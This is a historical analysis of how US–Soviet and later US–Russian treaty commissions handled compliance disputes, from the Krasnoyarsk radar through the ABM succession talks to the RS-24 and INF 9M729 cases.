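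Soviet officials already knew that the radar broke the treaty. Katayev (1986) wrote in an internal note of 24 December that it "indeed contradicts" Article VI, because its antenna faced into the country to cover a missile threat from the north-east. More technical discussion in Geneva would therefore have taught them little.

The exchanges were still useful. Podvig and Woolf think it important that both governments understood the complaint, even though they disagreed about whether the radar broke the treaty. Neither government disputed where the radar stood or which way it faced. The Soviet defence came to depend mostly on the claim that the radar was for space tracking, and the commission exposed how weak that claim was.

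### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union had its own complaint. The United States was replacing its old early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, with a phased array, and planned to do the same at Fylingdales, in England. The Soviet side argued that Article VI did not allow such radars outside a party's territory, and that the new models resembled missile-defence radars.

The United States replied that the treaty restricted only radars deployed after 1972 and that it had operated warning radars at both sites before then. It said that replacing old equipment was modernization, which the treaty did not forbid. American officials also noted that the Soviet Union had told the SCC that it had a right to modernize its own warning network with phased arrays.

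The United States had a stronger case for the sites of its radars than for the new equipment. Both stations were older than the treaty, but Agreed Statement F set specific rules for large phased-array radars and did not specify whether replacing an older type counted as deployment. Podvig and Woolf judge that the Soviet complaint "appeared to have some technical merit". The Soviet Union could not obtain a finding against Thule in the SCC, just as the United States could not obtain one against Krasnoyarsk, and both governments kept building.

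Moscow proposed mothballing all three radars and dropping the claims on both sides. Washington refused to link the cases because it considered one radar illegal and the other two legal, and it did not want to make concessions to get a violation corrected.

### The argument over the commission

The radar gave the Reagan administration one of its best arguments against the SCC. In his 1984 report to Congress, Reagan said that the Soviets had been unwilling to meet the basic concerns his government had raised in the SCC. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was harsher in 1985, calling the process "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept" and "an Orwellian memory hole". A former official of the American arms control agency quoted these words to attack them in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a December 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times.

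The interagency paper of September 1985, which prepared the American delegation for the SCC's autumn session, contains much evidence for Weinberger's view. On several subjects, the agencies recommended that the delegation repeat what it had said in the spring. The United States regarded a new Soviet mobile missile, the SS-X-25, as a breach of SALT II, an unratified treaty that both governments had said they would respect. At the start of the spring session, the Soviet side announced that it had deployed 18 launchers for the missile. The American delegation could only object and reserve the right to respond.

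Intelligence secrecy made some disputes harder to settle. The United States complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests, which each side used to check the other's missiles. Soviet delegates asked which signals the Americans needed, but Washington was unwilling to say. When the Americans raised the development of new air-defence missiles, the Soviet side said it could not reply in substance because it did not know exactly what the concern was based on. Such answers may have been evasive, but the United States could not test them without revealing more of what it knew.

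The same paper shows that Washington had little interest in bargaining through the commission. The delegates were to demand that the Soviet Union dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar and to "avoid detailed technical discussions" about space tracking. They were not to renew an earlier offer of expert talks on the radar's use in crewed spaceflight. If the Soviet side presented nothing significantly new, Ellis could drop the subject for the session.

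US agencies also disagreed about a Soviet proposal for another way to dismantle missile submarines. The State Department wanted to accept it in exchange for rules on bombers. The Soviet Union claimed to have turned some Bison bombers into tankers, which SALT II did not count, but American intelligence still considered many of them bombers. The department thought this trade could force the Soviet Union to destroy up to 30 aircraft or other weapons.

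The Pentagon opposed this. It feared that the new procedure would help the Soviet Union convert old missile submarines into attack submarines or cruise-missile carriers, and it objected to making concessions in return for reductions that Moscow already owed. The objection was reasonable, but the Pentagon was opposing one of the few deals available in a commission that the defense secretary called useless.

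The commission could still reach agreements. In June 1985 the two sides signed a common understanding on concurrent operations, meaning the use of air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time. The subject arose from the same concern as the SA-5 dispute of the 1970s. The understanding limited concurrent operations while a long-range ballistic missile or a missile-defence interceptor was in flight. By late September the CIA's director had noted no further cases.

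The agreement was narrow. It did not cover the use of missile-defence radars during launches of air-defence missiles, or the use of both kinds of radar when nothing was in flight. The Soviet Union continued both practices, and the United States was still complaining about them in 1988. Three months was also a short time to judge compliance. Even so, the two governments agreed on a rule four months after Washington formally declared the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation.

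The former official who attacked Weinberger overstated the case for the commission. He wrote that the two sides had satisfactorily resolved every complaint of the 1970s, but the Soviet Union had kept the disputed SS-19 missile. He also said that Weinberger had ordered Ellis to use the SCC solely to accuse the Soviets and had forbidden him to explore questionable practices with them. The 1985 paper supports this second claim on Krasnoyarsk but not on the bombers, because the agencies recommended questions for Ellis to ask about how the Soviet Union converted and destroyed them.

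Weinberger was right that the SCC could not stop a programme Moscow was determined to keep. But his image of a carpet fits Krasnoyarsk badly, because the president told Congress and the public about the radar within about six months of its discovery. The Reagan administration had also narrowed what its own delegates could do. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the SCC's role was heavily downplayed throughout Reagan's first term, and that public allegations of cheating further limited useful dialogue in the commission. Under different American instructions, the SCC might have settled more of the smaller disputes, but probably not Krasnoyarsk, since Moscow was defending a radar it knew was in the wrong place.

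### Visitors in 1987 and a new price

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress and their technical advisers visit the site. They found the radar shoddily built, at least two years from completion and unlikely ever to serve a missile defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. Podvig and Woolf report that the visitors also thought the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty and doubted its value for watching space, so the article's headline made the findings sound better for Moscow than they were. The State Department said the findings did not change its conclusion.

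The visit gave outsiders a technical account of the radar. The SCC could not provide one because its proceedings were private. Moscow halted construction in October.

A month later, six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, proposed terms for a settlement in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987). They suggested extending the halt in return for a similar one at Fylingdales and talks on the American radars. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They advised keeping the other American accusations off the agenda of the coming summit and leaving them to the SCC. They evidently thought that Krasnoyarsk needed a decision by the leaders.

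In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. He did not mention Thule or Fylingdales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The new condition still required a concession from Washington, because it would have tied the United States to the treaty while Reagan was pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to develop missile defences.

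### The review of August 1988

Washington was considering whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which would let it suspend parts of the treaty. Colin Powell, the president's national security adviser, set out the choice in July in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Twenty senators had urged Reagan to make the declaration. Opponents answered that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, so a declaration without action might look weak. Under both options in Powell's papers, Washington would warn Moscow that there would be no START treaty until it resolved the violation.

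The treaty required a review every five years, and the third began in Geneva on 24 August. Karpov, who had been the deputy Soviet commissioner in 1974, led the Soviet side. At lunch on the first day, he told General William Burns, who led the American delegation, that Moscow recognized the radar was in the wrong location. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the White House messages about the talks and describes the bargaining that followed.

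Karpov offered to fit baffles that would restrict the radar's beam to space tracking, and to let Americans inspect the result. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said Moscow might have to destroy the radar. In return it would expect a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty, which was much less than the ten-year promise.

Later that week, on 30 August, Karpov backed away from the offer, saying that he had no instructions authorizing the radar's destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He suggested that the two countries instead run the radar together to track objects in deep space. The Americans refused because the radar would still be standing, and the treaty's protection came from the years a country would need to build one. The review ended the next day without a joint statement.

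Ifft thought both sides had missed an opportunity. He suggested negotiating the promise to dismantle at the same time as some positive words about the treaty, as well as criteria for recognizing a space-tracking radar, which would give Gorbachev "a small fig leaf". He noticed that some on the American delegation were full of "undisguised glee" that the problem remained. A Soviet diplomat, Yuri Roslyakov, told him that the radar had been a stupid mistake, that those responsible were dead and that Moscow might prefer to settle with the next administration.

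### What settled the dispute

In a September 1989 letter to President George H. W. Bush, Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar. Podvig and Woolf attribute the decision mainly to Gorbachev's wish for nuclear disarmament. American officials had reportedly told Soviet officials that it would be difficult to conclude START, or to win the Senate's consent to it, while the dispute lasted. By 1989 the START talks had advanced far enough that Gorbachev would have lost a good deal if they had failed.

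The United States gained leverage by linking the radar to START. The Soviet Union could protect the radar with its veto in the SCC, but START needed Washington's agreement, and deadlock there hurt Gorbachev, who wanted the treaty. The threat to withhold START may have taken time to work because the United States had signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 with the radar still in place.

The commission's work made the threat easier to defend. After years of argument over the space-tracking claim, the Soviet Union had no convincing explanation left, and the United States could present its demand as a call to return to the treaty. Podvig and Woolf go further and argue that the public evidence and the SCC discussions were strong enough to convince Moscow to admit the violation. Katayev's note suggests that Soviet officials were convinced by 1986 that the radar violated the treaty, but they changed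 the policy only when keeping it threatened something Gorbachev wanted more.

### How much six years mattered

The delay did little military harm. Construction had stopped at least two years short of completion, so the radar never became operational. In January 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon 1986) reported that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, had told Congress how exposed the radar was to attack. Some intelligence analysts doubted for that reason that it would suit a missile defence. Podvig and Woolf consider it unsuitable for guiding interceptors in any case.

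The twenty senators disagreed, pointing to the radar's great power and its position near important missile fields. They also noted that building it so far inland gave up at least six minutes of warning, which seemed strange for a warning radar. The objection is serious, but Katayev described the radar in private as covering a direction of missile threat, and he had no need to repeat a cover story there. By 1988 the American government itself described the installation as "at least an early warning radar", with only a potential to support missile defence.

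Powell's papers describe a more substantial harm. Most government experts thought the construction already completed had reduced the warning time the treaty was meant to provide. The dispute also did political damage. As Podvig and Woolf note, the accusation helped the administration answer opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative, although a defence of American territory was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty. Officials who disliked the treaty therefore had reason to leave the radar standing as evidence against Moscow.

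The two governments could safely argue for six years because the radar was slow to build, easy to see and of little use without a large force of interceptors. The same process would have been far too slow for a violation that brought a decisive advantage within months.

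## Missile defence talks and the move from two states to five, 1992 to 2002

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its long-range nuclear forces were in four of the new states. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine together inherited more than 3,000 strategic nuclear weapons, and Russia had the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START five months earlier, but it was not yet in force. The United States therefore had to agree with the new governments on who would take over the Soviet seat, and the Soviet veto, in each treaty's commission.

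### The Lisbon Protocol

At one point the negotiators considered making only the United States and Russia parties to START and treating the other three states as "basing countries". One reason, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, was that full membership might have implied that the three owned the weapons on their soil, which would have conflicted with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three states objected that a treaty with Russia alone would not properly recognize their independence.

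The five governments signed a protocol in Lisbon on 23 May 1992 that made all four successor states parties to START. In it, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". They also promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years of START's entry into force, but did so in separate letters to the American president because they would not accept a protocol that singled them out.

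The four states took on the Soviet obligations together. START's limits applied to their combined forces, and American inspectors could use their ten warhead inspections a year in any of the four.

Each state had to ratify the treaty, so each could delay it. Russia's parliament approved START in November 1992 but would not let the government exchange the ratification documents until the other three had joined the NPT, according to the PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024). Ukraine hesitated longest. START entered into force on 5 December 1994, two and a half years after the Lisbon Protocol (Ivanova 2026).

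### Five states in the START commission

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) started work before the treaty was in force. On 23 October 1992 its five delegations signed new rules and began to apply them provisionally. The rules, in the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, kept much of the old two-sided structure. The United States and any one successor state could set the date of a session. The United States could demand a special session about an urgent compliance concern over any of the four successor states, and each of them could demand one about the United States but not about another successor state.

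The United States and at least one other party first had to sign an agreement. The United States then sent the text to every party that had not signed, and each had 30 days to accept or object. A state that objected had to explain why and attend the next session, unless the parties had resolved the objection by then. Silence legally counted as consent, but any signatory could suspend this rule for a particular agreement if it gave its reasons. The agreement entered into force only when all five states had consented.

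Two states could therefore no longer settle a matter permanently on their own. They could sign a text and agree to observe it temporarily between themselves, as long as it did not alter rights and obligations under the treaty, but a single objection from a third state would keep the text from entering into force.

Under the two-key rule, a government could block a decision by doing nothing, but the rule on silence let a decision through unless a government used its veto. This was sensible for technical business in which Belarus or Kazakhstan might have little interest. On the same day, the five delegations signed a list of corrections to the treaty's documents. One replaced a single Russian word, and another raised the declared number of spare Soviet mobile missiles from 60 to 66.

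### Successors to the ABM Treaty

Russia had inherited most of the Soviet missile defences and looked like the natural successor under the ABM Treaty, but some of the equipment was in other former Soviet republics. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) lists two early-warning radars in Ukraine and one each in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. The test range for interceptors was also in Kazakhstan. The treaty barred the transfer of missile defence systems to other states, so Russia could not have left these sites to its neighbours. Russia was also building a radar in Belarus to replace the one in Latvia. If Russia had been the only successor, the new radar would have been outside its territory and, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, would have broken the rule that early-warning radars must stand on the periphery of national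 territory.

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) took up the question in late 1993. The United States proposed opening the treaty to any former Soviet republic that wanted to join, although the Pentagon reportedly preferred fewer parties, because more could make later amendments harder. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took part in the talks. On 26 September 1997, they and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding that named the four as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty.

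The four states were to share one missile defence site and 15 launchers at test ranges. The "periphery" became the edge of their combined territory, and they could keep using radars in other countries with those countries' consent.

The five states signed new rules for the SCC on the same day. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1997), the delegations attending a session had to agree on a text by consensus, so any one of them could block it. The United States then had 15 days to notify any absent party, which had 30 days to object, and silence again meant approval. If a state objected and then missed the next session, its objection lapsed unless it renewed the objection in writing before the session closed. If the delegations changed the text to meet an objection, the procedure began again.

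Each agreement needed the approval of all five states, and these rules, unlike those for START, did not provide for temporary observance. The United States and Russia could reach an agreement alone only if the other three did not attend and then raised no objection.

The rules contained no voting procedure, so the other four states could not have imposed a treaty change on the United States by four votes to one, as some American critics feared. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Right to Approve ABM Treaty Changes Must Be Upheld* raised a more realistic worry in 1997, that Washington would have to negotiate with four partners instead of one. John Holum, the director of the American arms control agency, replied that the three new states had already joined the SCC's talks on missile defence without complicating them. But those talks were mainly a contest between Washington and Moscow.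 An amendment that also affected the other three states' interests would have been a better test, but none got far enough to provide one.

### The line between theatre and strategic defences

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot interceptors had limited success against them. The United States then put more effort into theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies in one region from shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not limit these systems directly, but the rule behind the dispute over the SA-5 air-defence radar applied to them too. The treaty did not define that rule's two key terms, "strategic" missiles and testing "in an ABM mode".

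In November 1978 the two governments had adopted a secret agreed statement on what counted as testing in an ABM mode, but they had never defined "strategic". SALT I had covered an old Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By that standard, a defence against China's CSS-2, which had a range of 3,500 kilometres, would have fallen under the ABM Treaty.

In late 1993 the United States proposed in the SCC that an interceptor should count as an ABM interceptor only if tests had shown it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The CSS-2 reportedly peaks at about that speed, and modern strategic missiles at 7 or more. Russia feared that advanced American theatre systems could also stop its own missiles, so it proposed a stricter rule that would count any interceptor able to hit a target moving at 3 kilometres per second, even without such a test.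 It also wanted to cap interceptor speed at 3 kilometres per second and to limit how many theatre systems each side deployed and where.

The speed cap would have allowed the American army's THAAD system, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, but not two navy designs at 4 or more. In 1994 the United States offered to accept the cap for land-based interceptors and for naval ones that worked in the lower atmosphere, if it could test faster interceptors up to six times a year.

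Then the Republicans won control of Congress. In January 1995, 17 House Republicans, including Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked President Clinton to suspend the talks, and 22 Republican senators complained that the concessions would extend the treaty to theatre defences. The two sides postponed the SCC's discussions for the first half of the year, and the United States reportedly went back to seeking limits only on the targets. Congress had probably changed the American position before there was an agreement to vote on.

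Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on general principles in May 1995, under which each country could deploy theatre defences that posed no "realistic threat" to the other's strategic nuclear force. By November the two governments had a framework for slower interceptors, but they remained deadlocked over faster ones through 1996. As with Krasnoyarsk, the delegates in Geneva needed a decision from their leaders, which came when Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997. Clinton accepted a ban on space-based theatre interceptors, and Yeltsin gave up the cap on interceptor speed. The delegates completed the texts that August, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Progress in Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Talks*.

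### The agreed statements of September 1997

The five states signed two agreed statements along with the succession memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* reprints both statements. The limits in the statements compare with the opening proposals as follows.

| Text | Top speed of interceptor | Top speed of target | Longest range of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal, 1993 | No limit | 5 km per second | No limit |
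| Russian counter-proposal | 3 km per second | 3 km per second | 3,500 km |
| Agreed statement on slower systems, 1997 | 3 km per second | 5 km per second | 3,500 km |
| Agreed statement on faster systems, 1997 | No limit | 5 km per second | 3,500 km |

A system that stayed within all three limits for slower systems was automatically exempt from the treaty. Faster systems had to meet the same limits on targets but were not automatically exempt, so each country still had to judge its own against the treaty and the secret definition of 1978.

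Some Russian observers claimed that the United States could not deploy a faster system until both countries agreed that it was legal. The Clinton administration denied that Russia had such a veto, and the text supports the administration. The parties undertook only to "hold consultations and discuss" each other's concerns in the SCC, without promising to wait for the result, so a side with a system to deploy could go ahead without agreement. The Pentagon had already concluded on its own that the navy's faster system complied.

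Russia had also wanted several bans but accepted statements of intention instead. Each party declared, for example, that it had no plans for theatre interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second on land or in the air, or 4.5 at sea. The parties were to update these declarations every year and could change them. Senator Javits had recommended much the same use of unilateral statements in 1979. In a separate agreement, the parties promised to exchange technical data on their theatre systems every year and to give notice of tests.

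Arms control specialists objected that an interceptor able to hit a target travelling at 5 kilometres per second would still be of some use against one travelling at 7. They also thought "realistic threat" was a weaker standard than the treaty's own, which barred giving any interceptor the ability to stop even one strategic missile. Both points are sound, and they explain why Russia had wanted a cap on interceptor speed. Conservatives, by contrast, feared that American officials would "dumb down" their own systems to avoid arguments in the commission.

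### The Senate's claim

None of these agreements took effect. All of them, including the SCC's new rules, depended on the succession memorandum, which all five states had to ratify or approve. Ukraine ratified it (Arms Control Association, *Ukraine Ratifies ABM Succession MOU*) and Kazakhstan approved it by a law of July 2001 (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2001), but the United States never did either.

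The Senate had always had a vote on amendments to the ABM Treaty, and the dispute in the 1990s was over what counted as one. Under a 1994 law, an agreement that substantively modified the treaty would bind the United States only with the Senate's consent, but Congress did not define "substantively".

The administration argued that the memorandum left the treaty's limits unchanged and that recognizing successor states was the president's job. The administration had some precedent, because the Senate, though it had reviewed the Lisbon Protocol, had not asked to review similar arrangements for the INF Treaty. Many members of Congress replied that the memorandum gave rights to new states and changed the territory the treaty covered. The second objection was strong, because the new definition of "periphery" would have made a radar in Belarus legal.

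The administration conceded sooner on the agreed statements. It first called them clarifications, then acknowledged in 1996 that the one on slower systems was a substantive change. Even then, it suggested that Congress had already approved the terms by passing a defence law that used the same figures of 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres. In March 1997 it agreed to submit both statements to the Senate.

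Congress had to pressure the president to submit the ABM memorandum. In 1996 the House tried to withhold the SCC's funding until he promised to submit any new agreements. The final law withheld the money only until he explained his legal position, which he did that November. The Senate had more leverage in the spring of 1997, when the administration wanted its consent to an amendment of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It consented on the condition that the president certify, before completing ratification, that he would submit the memorandum as well.

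One senator called the condition "probably unconstitutional but certainly unwise" (Congressional Record). The administration did not have the votes to defeat it, and Clinton gave the certification in May, "without prejudice to the legal principles involved" (Acronym Institute, 1997). Washington had similarly used START as leverage against Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Some senators who supported the ABM Treaty wanted a vote only to protect the Senate's role, while other senators wanted to use the debate to attack the treaty. Clinton then put off submitting the package of agreements, which five delegations had signed, until the Russian parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but by then Clinton was seeking much larger changes to the ABM Treaty, and the Congressional Research Service thought he might hold the package back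 while he negotiated those changes.

All five states took part in the SCC despite the failure, according to SIPRI's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear*. The United States lost little, because it could go on judging its own theatre systems as before. Russia lost more, because the ban on space-based theatre interceptors and the yearly exchange of data never became binding.

### The American withdrawal

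The 1997 agreements, which never entered into force, would not have lifted the ABM Treaty's ban on defending a country's whole territory. In January 2000 the Clinton administration gave Russia a draft protocol that would have allowed each country a limited national defence. According to NTI, the United States planned a site in Alaska with up to 100 interceptors and a new radar, and admitted that this would violate the treaty as it stood. Russia preferred to keep the existing text, and its refusal was enough to block the amendment.

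George W. Bush, who became president in 2001, wanted to get rid of the treaty. In July a Pentagon review group warned that planned tests could violate it, for instance by using ship-based radars to track long-range targets. Senior officials said they would postpone or change a test rather than break the treaty. The treaty therefore still restrained the United States, which gave Bush a stronger reason to leave it. He and Vladimir Putin failed to agree at a summit in Texas that November.

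Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December. The United States sent it to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, although the memorandum making those three countries parties to the treaty had never taken effect. The treaty required the United States to name the "extraordinary events" that justified withdrawal. It cited states and other groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and claimed that some had recently shown they were ready to use such weapons against the United States. The connection between the 11 September attacks and missile defence was debatable, since the attackers had used hijacked airliners, but Russia could not block the withdrawal on those grounds.

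Russia's veto had prevented Washington from amending the treaty and may have made withdrawal more likely, because a government that cannot change a treaty has less reason to stay in it. But a more flexible Russian position might not have kept Bush in the treaty, because his administration preferred to leave, together with Russia if possible, so that it could develop defences without limits.

Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had the means to overcome any new missile defence. On 14 June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it was withdrawing from START II.

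## One dispute settled and one not: the START and INF commissions

When the ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, START and the INF Treaty were still in force, each with its own joint commission. Russia later developed two missiles that seemed to break the rules, one under each treaty. In 2007, the United States and Russia agreed on how to mark the RS-24, a long-range missile under START, and let its tests continue. They argued for six years over how far the 9M729, a cruise missile, could fly, but never agreed, and the INF Treaty ended in August 2019.

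### The START commission's routine work

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) regularly had issues to resolve because START relied on inspectors who visited the other side's missile bases, test ranges and factories. By March 2002 its members had signed 49 agreements, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Agreements*. The subjects included the aircraft that carried inspectors, the use of radiation detectors and the cost of equipment to play back missile test data. The delegations reportedly signed 13 agreements at a single session in 1997. According to the Acronym Institute, most of these dealt with the size of inspected sites and allowed a smaller inspection area once a site was shown to be free of nuclear weapons.

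The delegations also issued 35 joint statements by July 2001. These examples come from the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*:

| Date | Subject | What the parties settled |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | Telling training missiles from real ones | Each training missile has a visible mark, such as a hole at least 25 mm wide drilled into a Peacekeeper's first stage |
| March 2000 | Bombers damaged beyond repair | They count under the treaty until their owner destroys them by the agreed method |
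| December 2000 | SS-24 missiles in Ukraine | Ukraine may destroy them in two phases, normally five to eight missiles at a time, with inspections in both |
| July 2001 | Secret assembly of mobile missiles | Inspectors at a suspect site may read the identification data on every mobile missile there |

The parties could settle part of a subject and leave the rest unresolved. In December 2000 Russia maintained that the United States had to destroy its Peacekeeper missiles under START's rules for mobile missiles. The American representative replied that the new phased method for the SS-24s could not bind the United States on its Peacekeepers. The two sides signed the SS-24 agreement despite this dispute, and each recorded its position in a statement published by the U.S. Department of Defense.

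Complaints about compliance took longer. The Washington Times (2010) reported that in 2005 the State Department listed several it had been pressing for years. The department said that American inspectors could not tell whether Russia was exceeding the warhead limits, and that Russia had failed to account for some mobile missiles, refused to let inspectors measure missile canisters and withheld test data.

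The two sides made progress on the warheads in May 2007. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) records that Russia held a demonstration to help confirm that its SS-25 missiles carried no more warheads than START attributed to them. By 2010 Washington regarded its concerns about warhead inspections and the movement of mobile missiles as resolved, according to the Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance*.

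Other complaints were still open when START expired on 5 December 2009. Rose Gottemoeller, the American official responsible for verification, told senators that the two sides had satisfactorily resolved most complaints and that Russia had stayed within START's central limits throughout. She called the remaining complaints minor technical matters that "went away when START went out of force" (quoted in Arms Control Association 2010). Russia's Foreign Ministry published its own report complaining about American compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*.

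The Moscow Times reported that the two governments had agreed to keep the unresolved disputes confidential, so outsiders cannot check how minor they were. The treaty's expiry did not resolve them. Still, the commission had dealt with many technical matters and at least some of the serious complaints.

### The RS-24 and its red-painted canister

START limited each type of missile as well as the totals. It attributed a number of warheads to each type, and neither side could raise that number for an existing type. Either side could introduce a new type, but only if it differed substantially from the old ones. Without this rule, a government could have added warheads to an existing missile and called it a new type.

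The treaty also had a formula to stop a government from testing a large new missile with one small warhead and adding more later. The minimum count was 40 per cent of the weight the missile could carry, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, and rounded down. A missile that could carry 1,200 kilograms, tested with a 150-kilogram warhead, would count as having at least three. If the front section was of a fundamentally new design, the JCIC had to agree on whether the formula applied. The treaty text, reprinted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, also specified what would happen until the commission agreed, so a government could gain less by stalling.

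In the early 2000s, Russia had two types of long-range land-based missile with a single warhead, the older Topol (SS-25) and the newer Topol-M (SS-27). Only the Topol-M was still in production, and it was replacing old missiles that carried several warheads each, so Russia's number of land-based warheads was going to fall sharply. According to Podvig and Woolf, Russia's only practical way to prevent this was to put several warheads on the Topol-M. In 2007 Russia tested such a missile and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

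Podvig and Woolf consider the RS-24 essentially identical to the Topol-M. They write that its development would normally have counted as a violation of START, arguably a militarily significant one, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States nevertheless chose not to complain formally.

The delegations recorded their solution on 5 December 2007, in texts that appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007). Russia had converted one Topol-M test launcher for the new missile by replacing cables and boxes of launch equipment. The two governments agreed on how inspectors would recognize the launcher and the missile:

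- Russia would list the launcher separately in the data it exchanged under START, mark it with paint or in a similar way, and give the United States a photograph of the marking.
- American inspectors could examine the launcher when they visited the Plesetsk test range.
- Each RS-24 would leave the factory in a canister with a removable front section painted red and a four-digit number on its left side.
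- The United States would rely on its existing checks at the gate of the factory, in the town of Votkinsk, to identify the canisters.

START normally required a new type to have "functionally-related observable differences" from the old one. The RS-24 had none, so the delegations used paint.

Russia accepted because it could go on testing a missile it badly wanted without facing a formal accusation. The American reasons are less clear, and Podvig and Woolf say only that Washington apparently made a political decision. The settlement did help the United States by giving inspectors at the factory gate an agreed way to tell the two missiles apart. Without an agreement, Russia would probably have continued its tests anyway. Deadlock would have hurt both governments, which is unusual in the commissions' history.

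### Whether paint emptied the rule

A critic could object that the commission avoided a dispute by making the rule meaningless. START required a substantial difference so that nobody could add warheads by renaming a missile. Russia appeared to do that, and the two sides then treated a red section as the required difference.

The earlier marks on training missiles do not justify this solution, because those missiles really were different. They had inert propellant, whereas the RS-24 was close to a Topol-M with more warheads. The delegations also adopted the solution in a pair of plenary statements, whereas the American president would have had to send a formal amendment to the Senate. If two governments can waive a limit this easily, they may stop taking other limits seriously.

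The reply is that the rule's larger purpose was to cap the total number of warheads and make them countable, and the settlement was compatible with both aims. Russia stayed within the central limits for all 15 years of START, and American inspectors could tell an RS-24 from a Topol-M.

The statements were also narrow. They dealt with a prototype and one test launcher, and the United States did not agree in them that the RS-24 was different enough to be a new type. START expired exactly two years later, but Russian commanders had expected the missile to need about three more years, so most of the extra warheads probably entered service after the rule had lapsed. If START had had another ten years to run, the same concession would have harmed the United States far more.

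The rule mainly benefited the United States, so it was entitled to decide that enforcing it was not worth a quarrel. This defence would be weaker for a limit that also protected other countries, since two governments could waive it without those countries' consent.

### A cruise missile the inspectors never saw

The INF Treaty had largely achieved its purpose by 1991, when the two sides finished destroying more than 2,600 missiles. Inspections continued until May 2001, after which each side could verify compliance only through its national technical means. The Special Verification Commission (SVC), which met only on request, had held 29 sessions by 2003, then did not meet again for 13 years.

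The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles. A party could still develop cruise missiles for ships and aircraft, and test them on land from a fixed launcher. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception to hide a ground-launched missile, the 9M729. Russia first tested it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the ban, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile that could fly to a banned range.

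Coats said that Russia had probably begun the work by the mid-2000s and had completed its tests by 2015. His account comes from one side of the dispute. Podvig and Woolf, who are more detached, think the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles in the two sets of tests were identical. If they were, deploying the 9M729 broke the treaty.

### Thirteen years without a meeting

American officials reportedly noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008 and began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They raised it with Russia in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation, and President Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin proposing talks.

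The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *U.S. Calls For Meeting With Russia Over Missile Treaty Dispute* reports that many arms control experts urged Washington to convene the SVC, but that Gottemoeller said a meeting would not help because the United States had already given Russia adequate information. American officials pursued the complaint through ordinary diplomatic meetings instead.

In January 2016, senior officials were still saying that Russia had not deployed the missile. By October, some feared that Russia was building more missiles than it needed for tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*. *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (Reif 2016) reported that the State Department had confirmed its request for a meeting.

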